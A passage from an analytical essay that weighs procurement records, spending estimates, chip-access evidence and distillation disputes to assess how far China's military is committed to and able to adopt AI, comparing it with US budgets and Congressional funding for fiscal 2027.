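The original Chinese wording matters most for the alarming examples. The word *mubiao* can mean a target to attack or an object to detect, so several requests about "space targets" may concern watching satellites rather than shooting at them. Some of the "algorithms" in those requests may be ordinary orbital mechanics. The researchers included requests they were unsure about.

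The study also does not count requests by purpose, because many were too vague or covered several purposes. This was probably wise, but it means the study can't show whether deepfakes account for 1% of the requests or 0.1%, and a striking request shows only that at least one unit wanted the technology.

Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests doesn't give a reliable success rate. The requests include early announcements of an intention to buy as well as formal tenders, so the same purchase could appear more than once, and the award data have a gap in early 2023.

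### How far the total depends on the search

A count by Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese organisations, shows how easily the totals change. For *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), Datenna searched more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020 for just two keywords, usually translated as "smart" and "intelligence", and found 1,617 tenders.

That is about 0.2% of the records, a tenth of the 1.9% in CSET's 2021 study. The number of tenders over about five years is also lower than the number of awards McFaul and colleagues found in two. The gap arises partly because the two keywords can miss a contract for a neural network or speech recognition, and partly because Datenna divided by procurement records in general and CSET only by contract awards. The gap doesn't show that either count is wrong, but a statement such as "the PLA has issued 1,617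 AI tenders" means very little without the search terms.

The finding that the PLA buys AI for many purposes is better supported. Datenna sorted its tenders into infrastructure security, information gathering, training and intelligent combat systems, and CSET's studies contain many examples of all four. Searches using three different methods all returned a wide range of uses, so the breadth is probably real.

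### From a contract to a working system

A contract award shows that a buyer chose a supplier, but not that the supplier delivered anything, that the product worked or that anybody used it. The 2020 records include 2,845 notices of changes or cancellations, so at least some purchases did not go as planned. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish whether all the products had been built (Taipei Times, 2025). Probasco and colleagues also had no information on how well the systems performed or whether units adopted them.

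Headlines often omit this limit. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) cites procurement records showing that the PLA "sought" servers able to run Chinese language models. A request for servers doesn't prove that the PLA is using such models in cyber drills, though it may well be.

Procurement records are much stronger evidence when another source confirms them. In 232 of the 343 contracts from 2020, the notice named the unit or company that would use the product. The Rocket Force, for instance, ordered a tethered drone for its 613 Brigade in Shangrao, so an analyst can look for the drone in photographs of that brigade's exercises. Such confirmation already exists for the TB-001, which the Rocket Force has flown on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

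Outsiders also need to be able to check the analysts' work. CSET put the raw contract data from its 2021 study online, so anyone who disagrees with its definition of AI can apply another. Anyone who wants to check the requests in the February 2026 study would have to ask the researchers for the sources.

### Orders from Beijing or local initiative?

One would expect thousands of small AI purchases if Xi had told every part of the PLA to adopt AI, but also if commanders and laboratory directors had small budgets, kept hearing about AI and bought whatever seemed useful. Companies and universities around the world have been doing the same without any order from the top. So the number of purchases alone hardly helps to decide between the two explanations.

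A project's size doesn't show how senior its sponsor is either, since small, short projects can evidently come from the top of the PLA's purchasing system. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the Central Military Commission's own Equipment Development Department advertised a six-month project in 2018 to build a database of open-source intelligence on foreign militaries.

The requests for base security are the best hint of central direction. Probasco and colleagues found the requirements of different installations "strikingly similar", which might mean that headquarters had issued a standard. But units may also have copied each other's notices, or taken the specifications from the same company's brochure. The many requests about submarines are a weaker hint. Chinese naval officers know that American submarines are hard to find, and would probably want help finding them whatever Xi said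 about AI.

Five organisations placed 290 of the 343 orders in the 2020 data, but these were bodies like the navy and the Ground Force, which contain many offices with their own needs. An individual notice may therefore reflect the wishes of one office. The security company Recorded Future (2025) used procurement records and other sources to study generative AI in PLA intelligence work, and warned that its sources did not necessarily represent official policy.

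Xi's repeated calls for intelligentization probably make AI projects easy to justify, while the units decide what to buy. This fits both the breadth of the purchases and the incompatible systems that PLA engineers complain about. If this is right, the records give decent support to the claim that the PLA is responding to its leaders' interest in AI, but they hardly support the stronger claim that Beijing can make the whole system follow one plan.

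The CSET researchers are more impressed because, according to The Decoder, they expect fast experiments to speed up the PLA's learning even if individual systems fail. This seems right only if someone collects the results, shares them with other units and buys the successful products in quantity. Otherwise, forty units could each test the same faulty target-recognition software.

Analysts could look for signs that the PLA is learning as an organisation by following products through the records over time. Larger orders from several services for something one unit had tried first would suggest such learning, as would requests that all specify the same data format. Finding no such orders would be harder to interpret. McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that does well on a public contract may later get non-public or invitation-only ones, so the PLA's most successful experiments may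 be the ones that disappear from the public record.

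## Comparing what the two sides spend

Contract notices give the prices of single purchases, but arguments about commitment usually rest on national spending totals. If China spent several times as much on military AI as the United States, that would be strong evidence for the resources statement. The best-known figures come from Alexandr Wang's testimony to the House in July 2023. He made two claims that his own sources don't support: that the PLA spends about ten times as large a share of its budget on AI as the Pentagon does, and that China spends about three times as much on AI as the American government.

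### What a fair comparison needs

Two spending totals are comparable only if they cover the same things in the same period. The definition of AI probably matters most, because analysts may differ on whether a drone counts as AI or as an aircraft, and drones cost far more than most software. The period also matters because AI budgets can multiply within two or three years.

Headlines about "what America spends on AI" can also refer to different kinds of money. The president requests money for a programme, and Congress appropriates some of it, all of it or more. An agency obligates money when it legally commits it to a contract. The contract also has a potential value, which is the most it could ever pay. Market research firms publish figures for what all the customers in a country buy.

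Both countries also have secret budgets. An analyst can leave them out for both countries or estimate them for both, but estimating China's secret spending while using only published figures for the US will make China's spending look larger by comparison.

A smaller problem is that wages and many goods are cheaper in China, so a sum converted into dollars understates what the PLA can buy with it. In their 2021 study of PLA contracts, Fedasiuk and colleagues converted at about seven yuan to the dollar. They add in a note that the yuan has more than four times the dollar's purchasing power, which looks like a misreading of a price-adjusted rate of about four yuan to the dollar. At that rate, the Chinese sums would rise by up to three-quarters, not fourfold. Even this adjustment is too crude for military AI, because it may suit Chinese programmers' wages but not the price of imported American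 chips.

The share of its budget that a military spends on AI is better evidence of how much its leaders care about AI than the total amount, which indicates how much AI the military can buy.

### Does the PLA spend ten times the share?

Defense One (2023) quoted Alexandr Wang telling the House that the PLA spends "somewhere between one to two percent" of its budget on AI, against 0.1% to 0.2% for the Pentagon. He based this on figures for 2020, putting the PLA's AI spending at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion out of a $178 billion budget, and the Pentagon's at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion out of $693 billion.

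Dividing these gives shares of 0.9% to 1.5% for the PLA and 0.12% to 0.19% for the Pentagon. The PLA's share is about eight times the Pentagon's whether we compare the low estimates or the high ones, and rounding makes it ten. In dollars, the PLA spends only twice as much. The gap in shares is larger because the Pentagon's total budget is almost four times the PLA's.

Fedasiuk and colleagues include both pairs of AI figures in their study but draw a very different conclusion from them. CSET summarised the PLA's investment as "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military".

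The difference arises partly because only the Chinese count includes unmanned systems, which make up 121 of its 343 contracts. The American figure of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion leaves out another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion that the Pentagon spent on unmanned and autonomous systems. China's official budget is also doubtful as a denominator, because SIPRI estimated the country's military spending in 2020 at $252 billion. The table shows the comparison after correcting for each problem in turn.

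| AI as a share of military spending, 2020 | PLA | Pentagon | PLA share divided by Pentagon share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang's figures | 0.9–1.5% | 0.12–0.19% | About 8 |
| Adding American unmanned systems | 0.9–1.5% | 0.36–0.69% | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Also using SIPRI's figure for China | 0.6–1.1% | 0.36–0.69% | 1.5 to 1.8 |

SIPRI's total for the United States is also higher than $693 billion, so using its figures for both countries would raise the last ratio slightly. The PLA still spends the larger share, but the margin is small given how rough the numbers are. In dollars, the Pentagon now spends more, at $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion.

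The PLA's AI spending looks like a large share of China's official military budget. People who think Beijing hides much of its military spending can't consistently rely on that figure, because the same AI spending is a smaller share of a higher budget.

### How $49 million became $1.6 billion

A deeper problem with the Chinese figures is that nobody observed most of the spending. Fedasiuk and colleagues found 343 AI contracts, of which 205 had a stated price, worth $49 million in total. (An endnote gives this as 3.5 billion yuan, which must be a slip for 0.35 billion, since the contracts averaged 1.7 million yuan.) The contracts cover eight months, so the yearly rate is about $74 million. The $1.6 billion estimate is about 22 times that. If the 138 contracts without prices cost as much on average as the others, the yearly rate rises to about $123 million, and the estimate is still 13 times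 as large.

The researchers got to $1.6 billion in three steps:

1. They took China's official defence budget for 2021, which was $209 billion.
2. Equipment made up 41% of the budget in 2017, the last year with details. Assuming that the share had not changed, they got $86 billion for equipment.
3. AI made up 1.9% of the public award notices, so they took 1.9% of the $86 billion.

The third step multiplies the equipment budget by AI's share of procurement notices. This works only if the average AI contract costs as much as the average of everything else in the budget, which includes warships, aircraft and missiles. The AI contracts averaged $240,000. American senators want to add $1.9 billion for a second destroyer in fiscal 2027, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, which would pay for nearly 8,000 PLA contracts of that size. Chinese destroyers are presumably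 cheaper, but a destroyer needs only one notice, just as a minor purchase does. If AI contracts cost a tenth as much as the average purchase, the PLA's AI equipment would cost about $165 million a year instead of $1.6 billion.

CSET presents the $1.6 billion as a floor, reasoning that the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and that a young technology gets more of its money through research than through purchases of finished equipment. Both points are plausible and give good reason to think that the PLA spends more than $74 million. But most public notices also leave out ships and missiles, so adding all the missing contracts could lower AI's share of the money as easily as raise it. The only real floor is the $49 million in contracts with stated prices.

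The result also depends heavily on which count of notices is used in the third step. Leaving out vehicles gives AI 1.2% of the notices and about $1.0 billion, which is within the American range that excludes unmanned systems. Counting only notices from the service branches gives 5% and about $4.3 billion. Datenna's two-keyword search gives 0.2% and less than $0.2 billion. None of these counts is obviously wrong, but the largest estimate is around 25 times the smallest.

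The upper figure of $2.7 billion comes from an earlier CSET analysis, which concluded that Chinese defence-related AI research in 2018 cost no more than that, "and possibly much less". So the range that Alexandr Wang used runs from a supposed minimum for equipment to a maximum for research. If both figures were exactly right, the PLA would have spent $4.3 billion on equipment and research together, well above the top of the range.

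Alexandr Wang's lower figure, 0.9%, is mostly a product of his method and shows very little about Chinese priorities. The method takes 1.9% of 41% of the official budget, so it always puts AI equipment at about 0.8% of that budget, however Beijing divides its money. Wang got 0.9% because he divided a sum based on the 2021 budget by the smaller 2020 budget.

Fedasiuk and colleagues were much more cautious than the people who quoted them. They concluded only that the PLA's annual AI spending was in the low billions of dollars, and warned that the two countries define AI and count spending differently. Given their method, they may have been too confident even in that estimate, though it could well be right.

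Someone with CSET's raw contract data could improve on the third step by calculating AI's share of publicly visible spending, which is the value of the AI contracts divided by the value of all public contracts with stated prices. This would remove the assumption that a software contract costs as much as a contract for a ship, but it still wouldn't show what the secret contracts cost.

### A market mistaken for a government budget

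The testimony's other comparison put China's spending at $14.75 billion for 2023 and the United States' at $5.5 billion, a ratio of about 2.7. AFCEA's *AI*, from an association of military communications specialists, quotes Alexandr Wang as saying that China was on track to spend "roughly three times the U.S. government on AI". TIME reported that China was spending three times more than "the U.S.", which changed the comparison from the US government to the whole country.

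His source for the Chinese figure was CGTN's *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023). The article, from China's state broadcaster, reports a forecast of spending in the country's AI industry by International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. IDC (2023) expected hardware to make up 56% of the Chinese market. The forecast is not an estimate of government spending, because it covers purchases by customers of every kind, from banks to factories. The comparison is therefore between spending by all customers in China and spending by one American customer.

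The same source supports the opposite conclusion. If $14.75 billion was about 10% of the world total, the rest of the world was spending more than $130 billion. IDC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Market Will Exceed US$26.7 Billion by 2026* (2022) ranked China second among countries. The United States almost certainly ranked first, which would make its market larger than China's.

The two governments' spending couldn't be compared. Three months before the hearing, Allen (2023) told a commission that advises Congress on China that Beijing doesn't disclose total national and local spending on its AI plan. The American figure is also less certain than it looks. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, put federal spending on AI research and development alone at roughly $3 billion (SCSP, 2024). With that figure, the same faulty comparison would have shown China spending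 five times as much as the United States instead of three times.

The $14.75 billion is not evidence of which government spends more, and it is even further from being evidence about the PLA. The Chinese government could still spend more than the American one, especially on civilian AI.

### What American contracts add up to

American totals have grown substantially since 2023 and are just as easy to misuse. For *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched for federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. They found 1,743 contracts for September 2023 to March 2026, with $7.2 billion obligated and a potential value of $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for $90.7 billion of the potential value, or 98.9%.

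Comparing the $90.7 billion with the PLA's supposed $1.6 billion would exaggerate American commitment, because the American figure covers two and a half years and is mostly money that nobody has committed. The $7.2 billion that has been committed comes to about $2.9 billion a year for the whole government. Denford and colleagues don't give the Defense Department's share, which is probably most of it.

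Most of the potential value comes from contracts whose price depends on later orders. Suppose an agency signs one with a ceiling of $10 billion and orders $300 million of software over five years. The full $10 billion counts toward the potential value from the first day, though most of it may never be spent. This matters because the potential value is nearly 13 times the obligated sum.

Keyword searches miss some American contracts, as they miss some PLA notices, but they also overstate the AI spending in others. If a contract for running a warehouse includes a small forecasting tool and mentions AI in its description, the search counts the contract's full value as AI spending. With ordinary contracts these errors may partly cancel out, but one huge contract with "AI" in its description can add billions to the total.

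The growth rates also need care. Denford and colleagues report that obligations rose by 966% from the $675 million in their 2024 study, but the new data cover about 30 months and the earlier data about 20. The earlier total also seems to include older contracts, because it covers 657 defence contracts, although only 489 new contracts from all agencies entered the data that year. Even allowing for these differences, the monthly rate rose at least sixfold. Some of that rise is probably relabelling, because companies and officials now have good reasons to write "AI" in a description that would have said "software" in 2021. The same is true in China, which is another reason to be cautious about rising counts of PLA notices.

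Still, a sixfold rise in obligations is hard to explain by changes in labeling alone, so it is fairly good evidence that the American government, and very likely the Pentagon, has put much more money into AI since 2023.

### The $54.6 billion request

The most striking American figure is the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that develops, tests and buys drones and other unmanned systems in large numbers. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Senator Joni Ernst describing a rise from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in fiscal 2027. Trimble, in *Debrief*, puts the 2027 request at $54.6 billion, more than 240 times the 2026 figure, out of a proposed defence budget of $1.5 trillion.

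The $54 billion was only a request, though many analysts would treat a similar announcement by Xi for the PLA as proof of total commitment. According to Puresource News, a small news site, $1 billion was in the base budget and $53 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. The group would have had up to five years to obligate the $53 billion, so even full funding would have meant something like $11 billion a year.

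Congress was unenthusiastic from the start. In June 2026 House appropriators released a defence bill of about $1 trillion (Insinna, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*, 2026). The bill gave the group $1 billion, which matches the base request. Senate appropriators were already doubtful about reconciliation that month (Novelly, *‘A terrible risk’*, 2026).

By November the larger sum had little chance of passing. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Senate appropriators moved some of the requested money into their own bill, including an additional $3 billion for the group, spread across the services. It isn't clear whether this comes on top of the $1 billion. *Coons* (Beinart,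 2026) reported on 23 November that Senator Chris Coons thought Congress was out of time for reconciliation and expected a final defence budget closer to $1 trillion. The House and Senate had still not agreed on the appropriations.

| The group's money for fiscal 2027 | Amount | Compared with fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested in total | $54.6 billion | About 240 times |
| Senate appropriators, if the $3 billion is on top of the base | $4 billion | About 18 times |
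| Senate appropriators, if it isn't | $3 billion | About 13 times |
| House appropriators | $1 billion | About 4 times |

Under these proposals, the group would get between 2% and 7% of what the administration requested. That would still be a very large increase from the $225 million it launched with in late 2025.

The administration put about $1 billion for the group in the base budget, where drones compete with ships, fuel and pay, and left the rest to a reconciliation bill that might not pass. Reconciliation had delivered defence money the year before, so the plan was plausible, but it avoided having to cut other programmes. The senators' $3 billion is smaller than the full request but a better sign of commitment, because it has to fit into an annual bill alongside everything else.

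Even appropriated money can take time to become equipment. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. The senators were arguing for steady yearly funding and their own role in providing it, but the slow rate of obligation does support their case.

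Not all of the group's money would be AI spending either, because a drone also needs an airframe, an engine and often a warhead. Anyone who counts the whole sum as AI spending would have to count the full cost of the PLA's drones too.

### China's official budget and the missing total

China's official defence budget has grown since 2021. In March 2025 the finance ministry told the legislature that that year's budget would be about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $246 billion. Fedasiuk and colleagues quote the Pentagon's warning that the published budget leaves out several major categories of military spending. SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending in 2020 was about 42% above the official figure. In December 2024 the Pentagon estimated that actual spending was 40% to 90% above what Beijing announced.

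The estimates differ partly because analysts disagree about what to include, such as research, paramilitary police or the coastguard, and partly because they treat prices differently. Few outside specialists think the official number is complete. The dispute matters for judging Chinese military power, but it matters much less for the question about AI. Applying the CSET method to the 2025 budget gives about $1.9 billion, and using a total 90% higher gives about $3.7 billion. Neither figure is really an up-to-date estimate of AI spending, because neither uses any new information about what the PLA bought.

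There seems to be no current public estimate of the PLA's total AI spending. People still quote CSET's 2021 estimate, which is based on contracts from 2020. Newer work by McFaul and colleagues adds up visible contracts but does not estimate total spending. The stated values of those contracts for 2023 and 2024 come to about $268 million a year.

The American government's contract obligations, at about $2.9 billion a year, are more than ten times the visible Chinese sum, which is the reverse of the claim made to Congress in 2023. Neither comparison is fair, because both ratios mostly reflect which records an analyst could find. American contract databases cover most unclassified purchases, whereas the PLA publishes only some of its own. The search terms also differ, the periods only partly overlap, and the American total includes some civilian agencies.

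On the resources statement, spending data show at most that China puts real money into military AI and that the visible part grew between 2023 and 2024. It is unknown whether AI's share of the PLA's budget is rising, or how many trained specialists the money has paid for. Growth in American spending is much better documented, although the administration's largest promise has mostly failed to get through Congress. Public evidence doesn't establish which country spends more on military AI.

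Beijing publishes no breakdown for most of what the PLA buys, so a missing total is not a sign of an enormous secret programme. Beijing could easily close the gap by publishing separate yearly figures for equipment and research, as many governments do. Outsiders could then test the 41% figure that has been used in place of the PLA's equipment budget since 2017.

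## Checking access to chips and AI models

A large budget produces military AI only if the PLA can also get chips, a capable model and suitable data. China's leaders can't get the best chips just by spending more, because American companies design them and Washington restricts their sale.

A military that is free to buy AI chips may still not have the hardware it needs. When the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, its staff soon found that the department's ordinary computers were completely unsuited to modern AI, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. The department had this problem even though its generals were enthusiastic and no export controls limited what it could buy.

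### Training a model and running one

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it does well on a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six calculations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the data. The finished model needs only about two per parameter for each token it writes.

In May 2025, according to CSET, a PLA research laboratory requested 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to work with two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 trillion trillion calculations, which would take 16 H100s about 30 years at 40% of their top speed. The same chips could generate a page of text with the finished model in well under a minute. So the laboratory, which was modelling electromagnetic and infrared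 signatures, almost certainly wanted to run or adapt a model that someone else had trained.

On a vehicle, memory can matter as much as speed, because the parameters have to fit on board. These are rough figures, assuming two bytes per parameter for the detector and the 70-billion model, one for R1 and half for the compressed model:

| Model | Parameters | Memory | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
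| Object detector for video | About 30 million | Under 0.1 GB | A small chip on a drone |
| Small language model, compressed | 7 billion | About 4 GB | A laptop-sized computer in a vehicle |
| DeepSeek-70B | 70 billion | About 140 GB | Two H100s |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 671 billion | About 700 GB | A server with eight H200s |

Distillation makes it easier to put AI on vehicles. Developers use the answers of a large "teacher" model to train a small "student", which needs much less computing power. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video even when communications are cut. Academy of Military Science researchers ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated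 operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy think DeepSeek's R1 is too big for small autonomous platforms, and that V3, another DeepSeek model, is more compact but sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. The size comparison seems mistaken, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two are the same size. The experts may have meant one of the much smaller distilled versions.

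Neither better chips nor distillation solves the shortage of combat data that PLA engineers complain about. A model distilled from an American chatbot can learn to write code, but it can't learn what a particular submarine sounds like if the chatbot wasn't trained on recordings of it.

### American chips in Chinese military tenders

The request for 16 H100s is one of hundreds for advanced American-designed AI hardware that CSET found in PLA documents from 2023 to 2026. The United States has banned exports of the H100 and the older A100 to China since 2022. A July 2024 request was for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide A100s or the still older V100s. If these are ordinary processor cores, that is about 1,140 running for a year, or perhaps a dozen modern servers. CSET doesn't estimate how many American chips the PLA uses, and many of the documents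 it reviewed require domestic technology.

The largest count comes from *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. It analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 name a specific AI chip, and the A100 appears most often, in 177. The buyers include every major service branch and the Central Military Commission's equipment development apparatus. One cyber unit wanted A100-class servers to run hashcat, a password-cracking program.

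Some of the 177 records probably describe legal purchases, since the period they cover starts well before the ban. The 58 records that mention the H100 are better evidence of illicit demand, because Nvidia had barely begun shipping that chip when the ban came. WireScreen also found failed tenders, so a record does not always mean that the PLA got the chips.

The National University of Defense Technology awarded the study's biggest contract, worth about $55 million, for a cluster of 474 computers. The contract's value is more than 200 times the average for AI contracts in CSET's data for 2023 and 2024. At about $116,000 each, the computers are too cheap to contain eight H100s apiece, but they could contain fewer or older chips.

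In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that at least seven Chinese universities that support the armed forces or the defence industry were seeking Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell in China. Two of them, Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, are among the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group with especially close military ties. Many requests were for small quantities, such as a single server with eight chips. Bloomberg found no violations of export controls, and it isn't clear whether any of them got the chips or what they wanted them for.

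There is less evidence of completed purchases. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that the Harbin Institute of Technology bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025 and that Beihang acquired a workstation with four in March 2026. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 a chip. Most of these buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry, but some may not work for the PLA.

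Nvidia says such numbers are trivial. Its spokesman John Rizzo pointed out that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Fifty-six chips are indeed useless for training a leading model. But Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics says that one eight-chip server is enough to adapt a leading open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, for autonomous weapons or cyber operations. This seems plausible, since eight H200s have enough memory to hold all of R1.

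On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Huang had never before acknowledged the smuggling of chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

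The admission is somewhat credible because it is awkward for Nvidia, which has argued for looser controls. But it is about China in general, and smuggling to Chinese companies would be compatible with Huang's claim that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. The tenders are much better evidence that military buyers want the chips, whether or not they rely on them.

### DeepSeek in military tenders

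The PLA can also benefit from American chips without owning any by using models that Chinese companies trained on them. In an October 2025 review of Chinese military records, Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that involved DeepSeek's models and just one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Beihang had filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft.

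CSET's examples are more varied. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". In August another unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, compare images and analyse flight paths. Others asked for the model to help control groups of unmanned vehicles or to help with propaganda and "psychological attack".

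The most impressive performance figure in the Reuters review comes from Xi'an Technological University, where researchers say their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours. But 48 hours allows only about 17 seconds per scenario, too little time for a planning team to read one properly, let alone assess it, so the comparison doesn't seem to reflect realistic human planning. Reuters couldn't verify the result, and the number of assessments doesn't show whether any of them were good.

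Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation found that DeepSeek tenders accelerated through 2025, with new military uses appearing regularly. Jamestown researchers counted dozens of procurement documents over about six months that explicitly called for DeepSeek. This growth is real, but DeepSeek only became famous in January 2025, so the number of tenders was almost bound to rise. Companies and local governments across China were also adopting the model in the same months.

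The DeepSeek notices are a tiny fraction of PLA procurement notices, but it's hard to say what share of PLA purchases they represent because the available totals conflict. The Jamestown Foundation says the procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, the 850,000 PLA records that Datenna collected for the years since 2020 would have appeared in 34 days, so the two organizations must be counting different things.

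DeepSeek's popularity also doesn't mean that the PLA trusts it. Defence researchers quoted by Jamestown complain about unstable response times, results they can't reproduce when the network is under stress, and tests too small to support conclusions. Some worry about data leaks and manipulation. Most of the contracts went to private companies, so military-civil fusion seems to work reasonably well here, at least at the contracting stage.

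### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models matter more to the PLA if they are nearly as good as American ones. The Pentagon's December 2025 report found that China's progress in 2024 had narrowed the gap, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*. In May 2026, Senator Slotkin put the gap at 6 to 12 months.

In a joint report with the House's China committee in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) rejected the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Its main example is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September, an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had considered it too dangerous for general release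 five months earlier.

This example implies a lag of about five months, which is hardly different from six. It also covers only one skill, and American companies have since released stronger models and have others they haven't released. At the end of 2026, the best public Chinese models are probably some months behind the best American ones overall, though the gap is smaller in some skills than in others. The committee's worry about cyber security is still reasonable, because anyone can download Zhipu's model and cheaply remove its safeguards.

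Being a few months behind may not matter much to the PLA. Armies take a long time to test and install software, so a brigade that gets a year-old model to work reliably is better off than one still waiting for the newest. The gap probably matters most for cyber operations, where a slightly better model might find a flaw that the older one misses.

### The dispute over distillation

American officials attribute much of China's progress to distillation. In a joint advisory from September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models, often through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. The agencies allege that Beijing probably knew, and they describe distillation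 as the core of these companies' development strategy.

Companies train leading models on trillions of tokens, so billions is a small share. But that share understates the tokens' value, because developers can use a small number of good answers late in training to teach a model how to reason. The advisory also lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models it says DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of V3. The discrepancy doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the details.

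China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said that distillation is a common technique, that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that Beijing would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The American agencies agree that distillation itself is legitimate, so the dispute is mostly about permission, concealment and scale.

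It is also uncertain how much distillation has helped China narrow the AI gap with the United States. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), an American official says the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Reuters adds that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power.

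Direct evidence of military use comes from a study by PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber unit in Beijing, which Reuters included in its August review of more than 80 papers and patents. The unit's researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they trained a domestic model to run entirely inside military networks. To produce the training data, they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, already an old model by then, to summarise software code. But Reuters describes this code as sensitive, which fits badly with their reason for wanting a domestic model.

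### Do export controls slow the PLA?

Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, argues that American restrictions limit both the chips that the PLA buys and the chips that Chinese companies use to train models for it. He cites a report that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, and puts their total computing capacity at less than 1% of what its American competitors produce. Zhu Qichao, a PLA colonel who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". The failed tenders and supplier shortages that WireScreen reported also support Bresnick's argument.

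The United States also has more AI chips in total, with 14.3 million to China's 4.6 million, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. But these totals may be misleading. CSIS argues that they matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory, and that China probably can.

Chinese companies have also got round the controls by renting chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (Tang, 2026), the Commerce Department tried to close this gap on 16 November 2026 by requiring overseas data centres that serve customers from China and some other countries to identify their end users. It's too early to see any effect.

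The opposite view is that controls push China to make its own chips and reward the suppliers that use them. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, written before the 2022 controls, warned that even a nationwide embargo on AI chips could be counterproductive. Beijing has since told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and Zhipu has released a model trained on domestic ones. Cheung found that in 2025 the PLA relied more on contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware, although Reuters couldn't confirm this. One of them, Shanxi 100 Trust, builds its systems mainly on Huawei chips and has won one of the biggest DeepSeek contracts.

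Bresnick replies that Beijing decided to become self-sufficient more than a decade ago and will keep trying whatever Washington does. The chip subsidies support his view, since they began in 2014, eight years before the controls. But the controls may have made Chinese companies more willing to buy Huawei's chips even when Nvidia's were better. Nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have grown without the controls, so any estimate of this effect is a guess.

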